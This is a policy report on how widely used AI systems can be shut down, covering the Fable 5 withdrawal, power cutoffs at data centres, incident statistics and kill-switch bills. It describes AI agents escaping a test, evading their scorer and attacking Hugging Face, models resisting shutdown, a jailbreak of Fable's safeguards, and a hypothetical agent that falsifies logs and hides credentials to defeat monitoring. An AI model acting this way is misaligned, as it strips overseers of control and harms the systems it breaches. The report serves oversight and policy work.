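# Keeping human control over widely used AI when its users want different things

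## What it means to control an AI system that many people use

Controlling an AI system means being able to influence what it does, including by switching it off. The systems discussed here are general-purpose ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out tasks for users. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by early 2026, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review commissioned by governments and guided by more than 100 experts. Companies, ministries and armed forces also use the same models.

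The users of an AI system do not all want it stopped or limited in the same circumstances. A hospital that uses a model to help keep its records will weigh a shutdown differently from a regulator who has just seen that model misbehave. Can anyone enforce a stop when the parties with some control over the system disagree? And does the answer change when the system is good at persuading people, including some who have a say in whether it keeps running?

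### What there is to stop

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a program made of many simple processing units joined by connections. The model's weights are numbers that record the strength of each connection. During training, software sets the weights by running the network over billions or trillions of examples and adjusting them when the output is wrong. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files that anyone with access to them can copy.

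Inference is the use of a trained model, such as when someone asks for a travel itinerary and a computer uses the model's weights to produce one. Serving millions of people at once takes whole data centres, but running a single copy takes far less hardware than training did. A ban on training would therefore leave every finished model running. Stopping a finished model requires access to its weights or to the machines that run them.

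Developers combine a model with other software to make a system that people can use. For example, the ChatGPT system combines the GPT-5 model with a chat window, content filters and access to the web. An agent is a system with tools and a goal. It can create files, act on websites and hand tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

Stopping an AI agent is harder to define than stopping a chatbot. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis without experiments, distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in. Turning off a chatbot's server ends the conversation, but an agent may already have placed orders, sent messages and set other agents to work on other servers, and turning it off doesn't undo any of that.

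### Four abilities

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, describes it as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. Both definitions include much routine correction. Control over shutdown is narrower and consists of four abilities: noticing a problem, deciding on a response, stopping the system, and keeping it stopped. Any one of these can fail while the other three work.

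Detecting a loss of control falls mostly to the developers. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detection relies on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring afterwards, with limited checking by outsiders. The tests have also become less trustworthy because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A dangerous capability can therefore go undetected until the public has the model.

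Deciding requires someone with authority and some idea of how bad things must be before that person acts. Somani and colleagues found that the safety frameworks AI companies had published contained no clear threshold at which an incident should set off an emergency response. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can have the legal right to switch a system off, and physical access to it, and still hold back because it has no workable substitute. They also note that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before anybody understands the cause. Acting that early presumably leads to some false alarms.

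Stopping is the simplest of the four when the model runs on known machines. Operators can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or cut the power. Stopping gets harder as the activity spreads over several companies and countries, because each of them may have to act.

Then the system has to stay off. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response to an emergency into containment, which stops the incident, and threat neutralisation, which removes its source. If the authorities relax containment before they have removed the source, they have to contain the incident again. His hardest case is an AI that has left dormant copies of itself on other devices. With a widely used model, anyone who has a copy and disagrees with the shutdown can also restart it. When there are many such people, keeping the system off is probably the hardest of the four.

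### Three ways a model reaches its users

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to a model, ranked by what outsiders may use, see and change, from complete secrecy to the free release of weights, data and code. Who can physically stop a model is a simpler matter of who has the weights and who runs the machines. On that basis, most cases take one of three forms: hosted, privately licensed or open-weight.

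A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls. People use it over the internet, through an app or through other companies' software that sends it requests. The developer can close one account, send a fix to everyone at once, or take the whole model down. If the developer rents its servers, the owner of the data centre can also shut the model down. A shop that has built a customer-service chatbot on the model can close the chatbot, but the model keeps running for everyone else. One company therefore has most of the means to notice a problem and act on it. This makes the model easy to stop, but it leaves the public dependent on that company's judgement. This control also depends on the weights staying secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to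 withstand the most capable attackers.

Under a private licence, the customer runs a copy inside its own network and can stop it. The developer may also be able to stop it, depending on what connection it keeps, but it may keep none. The clearest case is a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company had refused to give way over the possible use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic went to court and, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), told a federal appeals court in April that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, Anthropic has no view of them, no technical means of controlling them and no "kill switch" to shut them down quickly. A wire story in Gulf News, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its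 control over AI technology*, reports that the company also said it could not manipulate Claude inside classified networks.

The court was not reassured. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that on 25 September the judges ruled for the Pentagon by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from work that the department considered authorised. (In a separate case over a different rule, a federal judge in California had found that the Pentagon acted illegally in punishing the company for its criticism.)

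Anthropic's technical claim and the majority's fear can both be sound. A company with no connection to a classified network cannot switch off the copy of its model there, but it still shapes the next version it delivers. In this case, the developer knows the model best but cannot see what it is doing or stop it, while the customer, which did not build the model, can do both.

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Each person who runs a copy can stop that copy, but nobody can stop them all. Websites that distribute a model can delete it, which deters casual users but doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The developer also can't make anyone install a correction. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models.

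### The parties

Six kinds of party help run a widely used model, and they differ considerably in what they can stop on their own.

| Party | What it does | What it can halt on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs, builds or adapts the model | Every copy it hosts, and usually none that others run |
| Deployer | Puts a model to use in a product or an organisation | Its own product or installation |
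| User | Gives the system questions and tasks | Its own session, or a copy on its own computer |
| Cloud company | Rents out computing power in data centres | Whatever runs on its machines, if it can tell which customer is running what |
| Chip maker | Designs and sells the processors | Future sales; chips already sold keep working unless it has built a control into them |
| Government | Makes and enforces the law, and often buys AI as well | The systems it runs itself; for the rest it must order someone else to act |

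One organisation can fill several of these roles. Google develops the Gemini models, uses them in its own products, rents out data centres and designs AI chips. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was both a government body and a deployer. So different parties may be able to stop different copies of the same model, and the party that can stop a copy may have strong reasons to keep it running.

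### Loss of control, misuse and ordinary failure

People may want to stop an AI system because someone is misusing it, because it is faulty, or because they have lost control of it. A fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing scam messages is misusing a system that does what its user asks. An ordinary failure occurs when an agent helping with a survey of research passes an invented finding to another agent, which builds on it. Nobody intended the error, and the people in charge can still switch the agents off and correct the work. Loss of control would look more like an AI that evades its makers, acquires computing resources and copies itself so that it keeps running after they order it off. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats that scenario and the malicious use of dangerous knowledge as separate routes to catastrophe.

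Definitions of loss of control differ mainly on whether people can get control back. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require the loss to be permanent. A bill before the US Senate uses a still broader definition that covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, would include many ordinary bugs.

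In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) worry that such looseness invites false alarms. They propose replacing a single threshold with three grades, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences, such as human extinction.

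For questions about shutdown, the most useful definition of loss of control is close to the one Somani and colleagues adopt: a situation in which human oversight no longer constrains an AI system enough to prevent serious harm. This definition leaves open whether people can regain control. If the loss were permanent by definition, a stop order issued afterward could not restore control.

Some experts think the severe cases are implausible, while others take even extinction seriously. Much of the concern is about misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. In tests, models have sometimes interfered with their own shutdown. Stix and colleagues add that a malfunction could also trigger a loss of control, so solving misalignment completely would not remove the danger.

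Who or what resists shutting down an AI system depends on why it needs to be shut down. After an ordinary failure, the only resistance may come from people who would miss the service. Someone misusing the system has a reason to keep it running, and a misaligned system might itself act to stay on. Gruetzemacher also counts it as loss of control when people have depended on AI so heavily and for so long that they can no longer decide together to switch it off, even if the system isn't hostile and no criminal is involved.

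## Stopping a model that runs in known data centres

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic shut off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer, less than five hours after receiving a US government order. Both were hosted models released three days earlier. The withdrawal is probably the best evidence so far of how quickly a government can get a widely used AI system shut down, and of how many people lose the service even though they had nothing to do with the reason for stopping it.

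Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable was for the general public and had strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Nolan (2026), drawing on several media reports, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June.

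Officials spent hours early on the Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pull the new model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the timetable for the rest of the day. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1pm and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but offering no details. The models were still up when the formal directive reached Anthropic at 5:21pm, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10pm.

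The directive was an export control, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to the models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the directive by saying officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter.

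The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It therefore cut off everyone, even though the order didn't require it to cut off Americans. The company's other models kept running.

Anthropic obeyed the directive under protest. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the vulnerabilities Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic also doubts that any developer can currently make a model immune to such bypasses, or "jailbreaks", so it argues that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases by every leading developer. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

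Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government lifted its controls after a fairly narrow repair, which is some evidence that this flaw was small. The repair was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

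On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and on 1 July Fable returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms to follow. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover what evidence should be required before a system is switched back on.

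This was close to the easiest available test of shutdown. One company ran the service and could close it, and the model did not resist. The government relied on the company to switch the model off. The government's requests failed for most of a day, but after it sent a binding letter, the company complied within an evening, despite disagreeing with the order. If the company had refused, or if a customer had been running its own copy, the letter would have started a much longer process.

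Anthropic shut off two models for everyone because it couldn't tell which users the government objected to. To carry out the order as written, it would have needed verified nationalities for a service that, by its own account, reached hundreds of millions of people. The off-switch itself was precise enough to spare Anthropic's other models, though S&P Global called the response a global "kill switch" and Tech Policy Press called export controls a blunt tool. Collecting nationalities in advance would make a narrower stop possible next time, but everyone who wants to use a chatbot would have to prove their identity.

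### Choosing what to switch off

A stop can happen at levels other than the whole model. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the options by level, owner and action. The levels range from the hardware and buildings an AI system needs to the software and network connections through which it acts. At each level, someone has technical control and could carry out a shutdown order, but it may not be the company that developed the model.

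Every level also allows both narrow and broad actions. A network company can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. A data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire site. Acting on hardware is therefore not always more drastic than acting through software. Disconnecting one chip, for example, affects far fewer people than Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable did.

The right action depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the person's internet address, restricting access to the model, or disconnecting the chips involved. If an agent has escaped from a closed environment and its deployer hasn't noticed, the response may need several broader measures at once and more coordination among the companies that control them. Before ordering anything, officials would have to identify the source of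 the incident, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell where an AI attack comes from. OpenAI was testing what its models could do in cyberattacks with reduced safeguards. It used about 1,200 agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another. Perez recounts that the agents found a way to communicate, reached the open internet, and began trying to evade the automated scorer grading them. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

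Hugging Face could protect itself because it controlled its own machines, but this did not stop the agents, which could in principle have moved on to another target. Anthropic removed Fable in under five hours once it had an order naming the model. OpenAI needed days to establish that its own agents, running in its own test, were responsible. In an incident of this type, most of the delay probably comes before anyone knows what to switch off.

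Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so switching off one machine won't stop them. This is part of the reason companies are working on several defences at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports experiments with layers that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need.

### Six steps from monitoring to the power supply

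In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when the developer can't or won't act. They focus mainly on whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its power. They treat that as the last of six steps because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it can fail |
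|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem and monitor the system | Developer, deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it from the network voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud company | The agent has passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
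| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Force others to cut the facility's network connections | Internet carriers, exchanges where networks meet, the owner of the building | One missed connection is enough to leave a way out, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

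In the Fable withdrawal, the developer shut down the model, a step halfway down this list. Further down, the people who have to act know less and less about the AI system. A data-centre operator may know only that a customer is paying for some servers, and an electricity company knows how much power a building draws.

Colgan and colleagues describe four situations in which cutting the power could be the only option authorities have left. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to act because the system is running on its own. The AI may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may fail to agree in time that they have lost control.

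The paper argues that these failures are likely to happen together. A long list of safeguards looks very reassuring if each one fails for its own reasons. As an illustration, if each of the first five steps failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all five would fail in one emergency out of 100,000. But a system that can deceive the people watching it might use the same deception to defeat monitoring, delay the developer's decision and mislead the data centre. The failures would then not be independent, and multiplying their probabilities would understate the risk. In the extreme case, where one successful deception defeats every step, all five would fail in one emergency out of ten.

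How seriously to take this depends on what AI systems can do. There is some evidence for the first two steps. Colgan and colleagues note signs from testing that agents may be able to get around monitoring, and that agents have acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. They also argue that a system could arrange all the failures at once, but they give no example of this happening.

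The worked example uses a scenario of moderate danger, because officials facing a civilisational emergency might disregard the legal obstacles. A developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on leased servers in a shared data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the resulting agent or its hardware. So the developer can't shut the model down, much as Anthropic said it couldn't reach its models inside the Pentagon's networks.

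Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access, and revoking the known credentials leaves the others working. It collects payments that look like consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the organisations' defenders. It also gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

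At this point the developer can't act and the firm has no reason to think it should, which leaves the data centre operator. The operator physically controls the servers and could stop the agent quickly, but it might well hesitate to take an outsider's word against a paying customer with a valid contract and clean logs. If it refuses, somebody has to go to court, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route whenever private firms don't act voluntarily. Who has the authority to ask for a court order, and on what grounds, is a separate problem.

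Getting a court to disconnect a data centre could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), a news article on the white paper. The white paper concedes this. Disconnection is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

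Cutting the power helps only against a system that can defeat its monitors, deployer and developer but cannot move to other computers. Such systems could exist for a while, since a large model needs specialised hardware and an agent may have no access to its own weights. But an agent that can break into hundreds of organisations has had plenty of opportunities to find other computers, so it may not stay in a known data centre for long. Colgan and colleagues also observe that the places with enough computing power to run a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

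### Why cutting the grid connection leaves a data centre running

Data centres have their own backup power because their customers expect uninterrupted service. When the grid supply fails or its voltage moves outside the range the equipment can handle, the site automatically disconnects from the grid and keeps running. Batteries typically power the servers until the generators start, and the generators can then run for as long as there is fuel.

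At 7:56 in the morning on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused a short circuit. The line's protective equipment isolated the fault as designed, but equipment at nearby data centres had detected the disturbance and switched them to backup generation. Losing so much demand at once raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group of data centres to disconnect. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, put the total drop in demand at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest event of this type it has experienced. Total demand on its system fell by almost 4% in about a minute.

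The electricity companies did not disconnect these customers or decide when they would return. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of slides with preliminary findings from PJM and the utility Dominion, shows that the customers moved back to the grid within 30 minutes. After a similar event in 2024, which involved about 1,500 megawatts, most of the load stayed off the grid for hours. Power Magazine reports that the voltage dips behind that event each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and that the data centres' own protection and settings, not utility equipment, disconnected the load.

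If a utility deliberately cut grid power to a data centre, the site's backup system would respond as it does to any other loss of supply, and the servers would keep running the model. The cut-off would appear to the utility to have worked, because the site's demand on the grid would disappear. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, and call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best.

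To stop a model by cutting a data centre's grid power, the authorities would also have to disable its generators and batteries. That would require people on site or the operator's cooperation, and with either, they could turn off only the servers running the agent and leave other customers, such as a hospital or bank, unaffected. So it is hard to think of a situation in which cutting the grid supply is both necessary and sufficient. It does limit how long a defiant operator can hold out, if someone also stops fuel deliveries, but it would do little to stop an agent that needs only hours to copy itself.

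The grid is probably not a major obstacle to disconnecting a data centre. When PJM suddenly lost 3,800 megawatts of load, voltage and frequency swung widely, but PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. An order to disconnect one dangerous site would probably involve a much smaller load, and the grid operator would know about it beforehand.

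Some new data centres will depend on the grid even less. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the research firm Cleanview counted 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, where the plan is to generate power on site with gas turbines, generators or fuel cells. Local opposition and worries about reliability may stop some of them. Only a smaller group is meant to run mostly on its own power, and those data centres would have hardly any grid supply to cut.

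Following the Virginia events, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid has drafted rules that would require the owners and operators of large computing sites to register with it. The rules are meant to keep the grid stable, but officials could also use the register to find out whom to call in an emergency. It would cover sites that draw at least 50 megawatts from a high-voltage connection, which includes those that serve a model to millions of people but not a rented room that runs a few copies.

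### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Deliberate shutdowns like Fable's are rare, so most evidence about stopping AI comes from smaller failures. Perez studied these through the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version he used held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his rules for classifying incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the remaining 1,400, each without seeing the other's answers.

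The models classified each incident by whether the AI system was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped it, and whether a stop would have been feasible. If a stop was possible in principle but nobody had the means to carry it out, they also recorded whether what was missing was a technology or a legal or institutional authority. Perez fixed his procedure for settling disagreements before applying it to the full set, and he decided the hard cases himself. Removing the incidents in which AI played only an incidental part left 1,213.

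Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, about 80%. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off service in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, which is probably what most people imagine a "kill switch" to be, stopped the remaining 32.

The 80% figure is not the rate at which attempts to stop AI systems fail, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that quietly prevented harm is less likely to be included. Many incidents were also over before anyone could have intervened, such as a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry. Under Perez's rules, a withdrawal after a completed harm is not a stop, but that line seems hard to apply consistently. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed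 a pedestrian counted as a stop, but a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child did not.

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have acted and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but the means were missing, and which means were missing depended heavily on the type of harm.

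| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For informational harms, such as fabricated images or defamation, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene, but no one had clear authority to require it. For physical harms, the technical means were usually lacking. Incidents involving agents resembled the physical cases, with technical means missing in 30 and authority in only 5. But most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and just 6 involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about the systems in Colgan and colleagues' example. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that Perez classed as resisting a stop. One was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was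 the Grok chatbot, which kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents and on feasibility in 60%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, especially when most incidents belong in the same category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and dividing it by the largest value that difference could take. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez reports 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. The second figure implies that two coders guessing at the same overall rates would have agreed about 40% of the time, so 60% is a modest improvement. Kappa is known to come out low when most cases fall in one category, as they do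 here, but the feasibility judgements are still not very reliable.

Agreement between the models doesn't guarantee a right answer either, because two models that learned from much of the same text may well make the same mistakes. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the answer for 5. He deliberately picked difficult cases, so the error rate is probably lower elsewhere.

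The split between missing authority and missing technology is weaker still, because Perez has no figure for how often the models agreed on it. The split also depends partly on his choice to count deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as cases of missing authority, although he acknowledged in his coding instructions that nobody can yet screen such content reliably before it appears. Giving more weight to that obstacle would move many of those cases to missing technology and shrink the large majorities for missing authority among informational, economic and societal harms.

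That rule doesn't affect the result for physical harms, but that result rests on only 64 incidents. Of the 51 physical cases in which the technology was missing, 18 involved chatbots and other conversational systems rather than machinery, mostly where a user came to harm through self-injury or bad medical advice. The companies behind hosted chatbots could presumably have taken them offline for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable, but they seem to have lacked a reliable way to recognise a single dangerous conversation while it was happening and end it.

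## Who has the legal power to order a shutdown

A company may be able to switch a model off when no official has the authority to order it to, and vice versa. Perez breaks the problem into four questions: what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

His simplest example is the red button beside an escalator. It stops one machine, anyone may press it, and recognising that someone is in trouble takes no expertise. Even so, people may fail to use it. At a station near Boston in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and the man died ten days later. A sudden stop when there is no emergency can also injure riders.

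In the United States, it is mostly unclear who has the legal power to order an AI shutdown. The Commerce Department did not publish the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June 2026, or state its legal basis. An executive order signed a week earlier recognised the risks of advanced models and agents but did not establish who may order a halt. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request, also under protest, and Perez attributes the government's leverage in that case to voluntary agreements. He writes that, as of October, Congress had enacted no legal framework for stopping AI, and state laws imposed duties to report, assess or disclose.

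### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would answer most of Perez's questions for the largest companies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power that went into developing it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it meets three conditions:

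- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts anyone who runs or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the thresholds could change.

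Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Before deciding, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count:

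- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

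Three of these would let the Secretary act before anyone is hurt. But the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident has happened, not on a credible warning of one. The last is also so broad that, read literally, it could cover a coding agent that rewrites a test to pass it, and a company would have to report each such incident to the government within 15 days.

Neither of the two big cases of summer 2026 clearly meets these triggers. In the Fable case, researchers found a way past the model's safeguards. That made misuse possible, but it probably fits none of the four descriptions, so the bill would not have authorised the June order. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face looks like a much better fit, but the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking part in a test when they broke out. The government could reply that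 the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so this gap may be an oversight that a committee could fix with one sentence.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this through an audit, inspection or other technical review, and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The text sets no expiry date for an order and no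 test for switching the system back on.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, so the higher penalty would be ruinous. A company that takes in $100 million a day ($36.5 billion a year) could afford to pay for some time. But the Attorney General could also sue, and a large company would presumably find a court order harder to ignore than a fine.

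Lieu's bill, which would let companies build what they like provided they can stop it, went to committee, and Congress has not enacted it. Roll Call noted in July that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems that have certain precursor traits. It would also pause advanced development. The act mostly concerns what companies may build, so a pause alone would leave finished models running unless they fell under the ban. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a 23 November article from the risk management website Bureau of AI, discussed three proposals from California and Congress, none of which was law.

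### California changes course and Britain declines

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would also have required safety protocols before training began and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks, and requires the state to set up a system for reporting critical incidents.

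Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that his executive order gave two agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, including how to require a kill switch. The order gave no official the power to shut anything down. The order's scope was also unsettled at first, as a September announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), mentioned only requiring companies to develop an emergency shutoff.

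The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have independently verified plans for containing their models. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and they would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

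Allowing a shutdown order only after a company refuses a request suits a case like Fable, where officials told the company what they wanted and it acted only after a formal order arrived. It suits the Hugging Face attack less well, because OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents were responsible, and until then nobody knew to make a request that it could refuse. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority". California has yet to settle its thresholds, triggers and appeals, and legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

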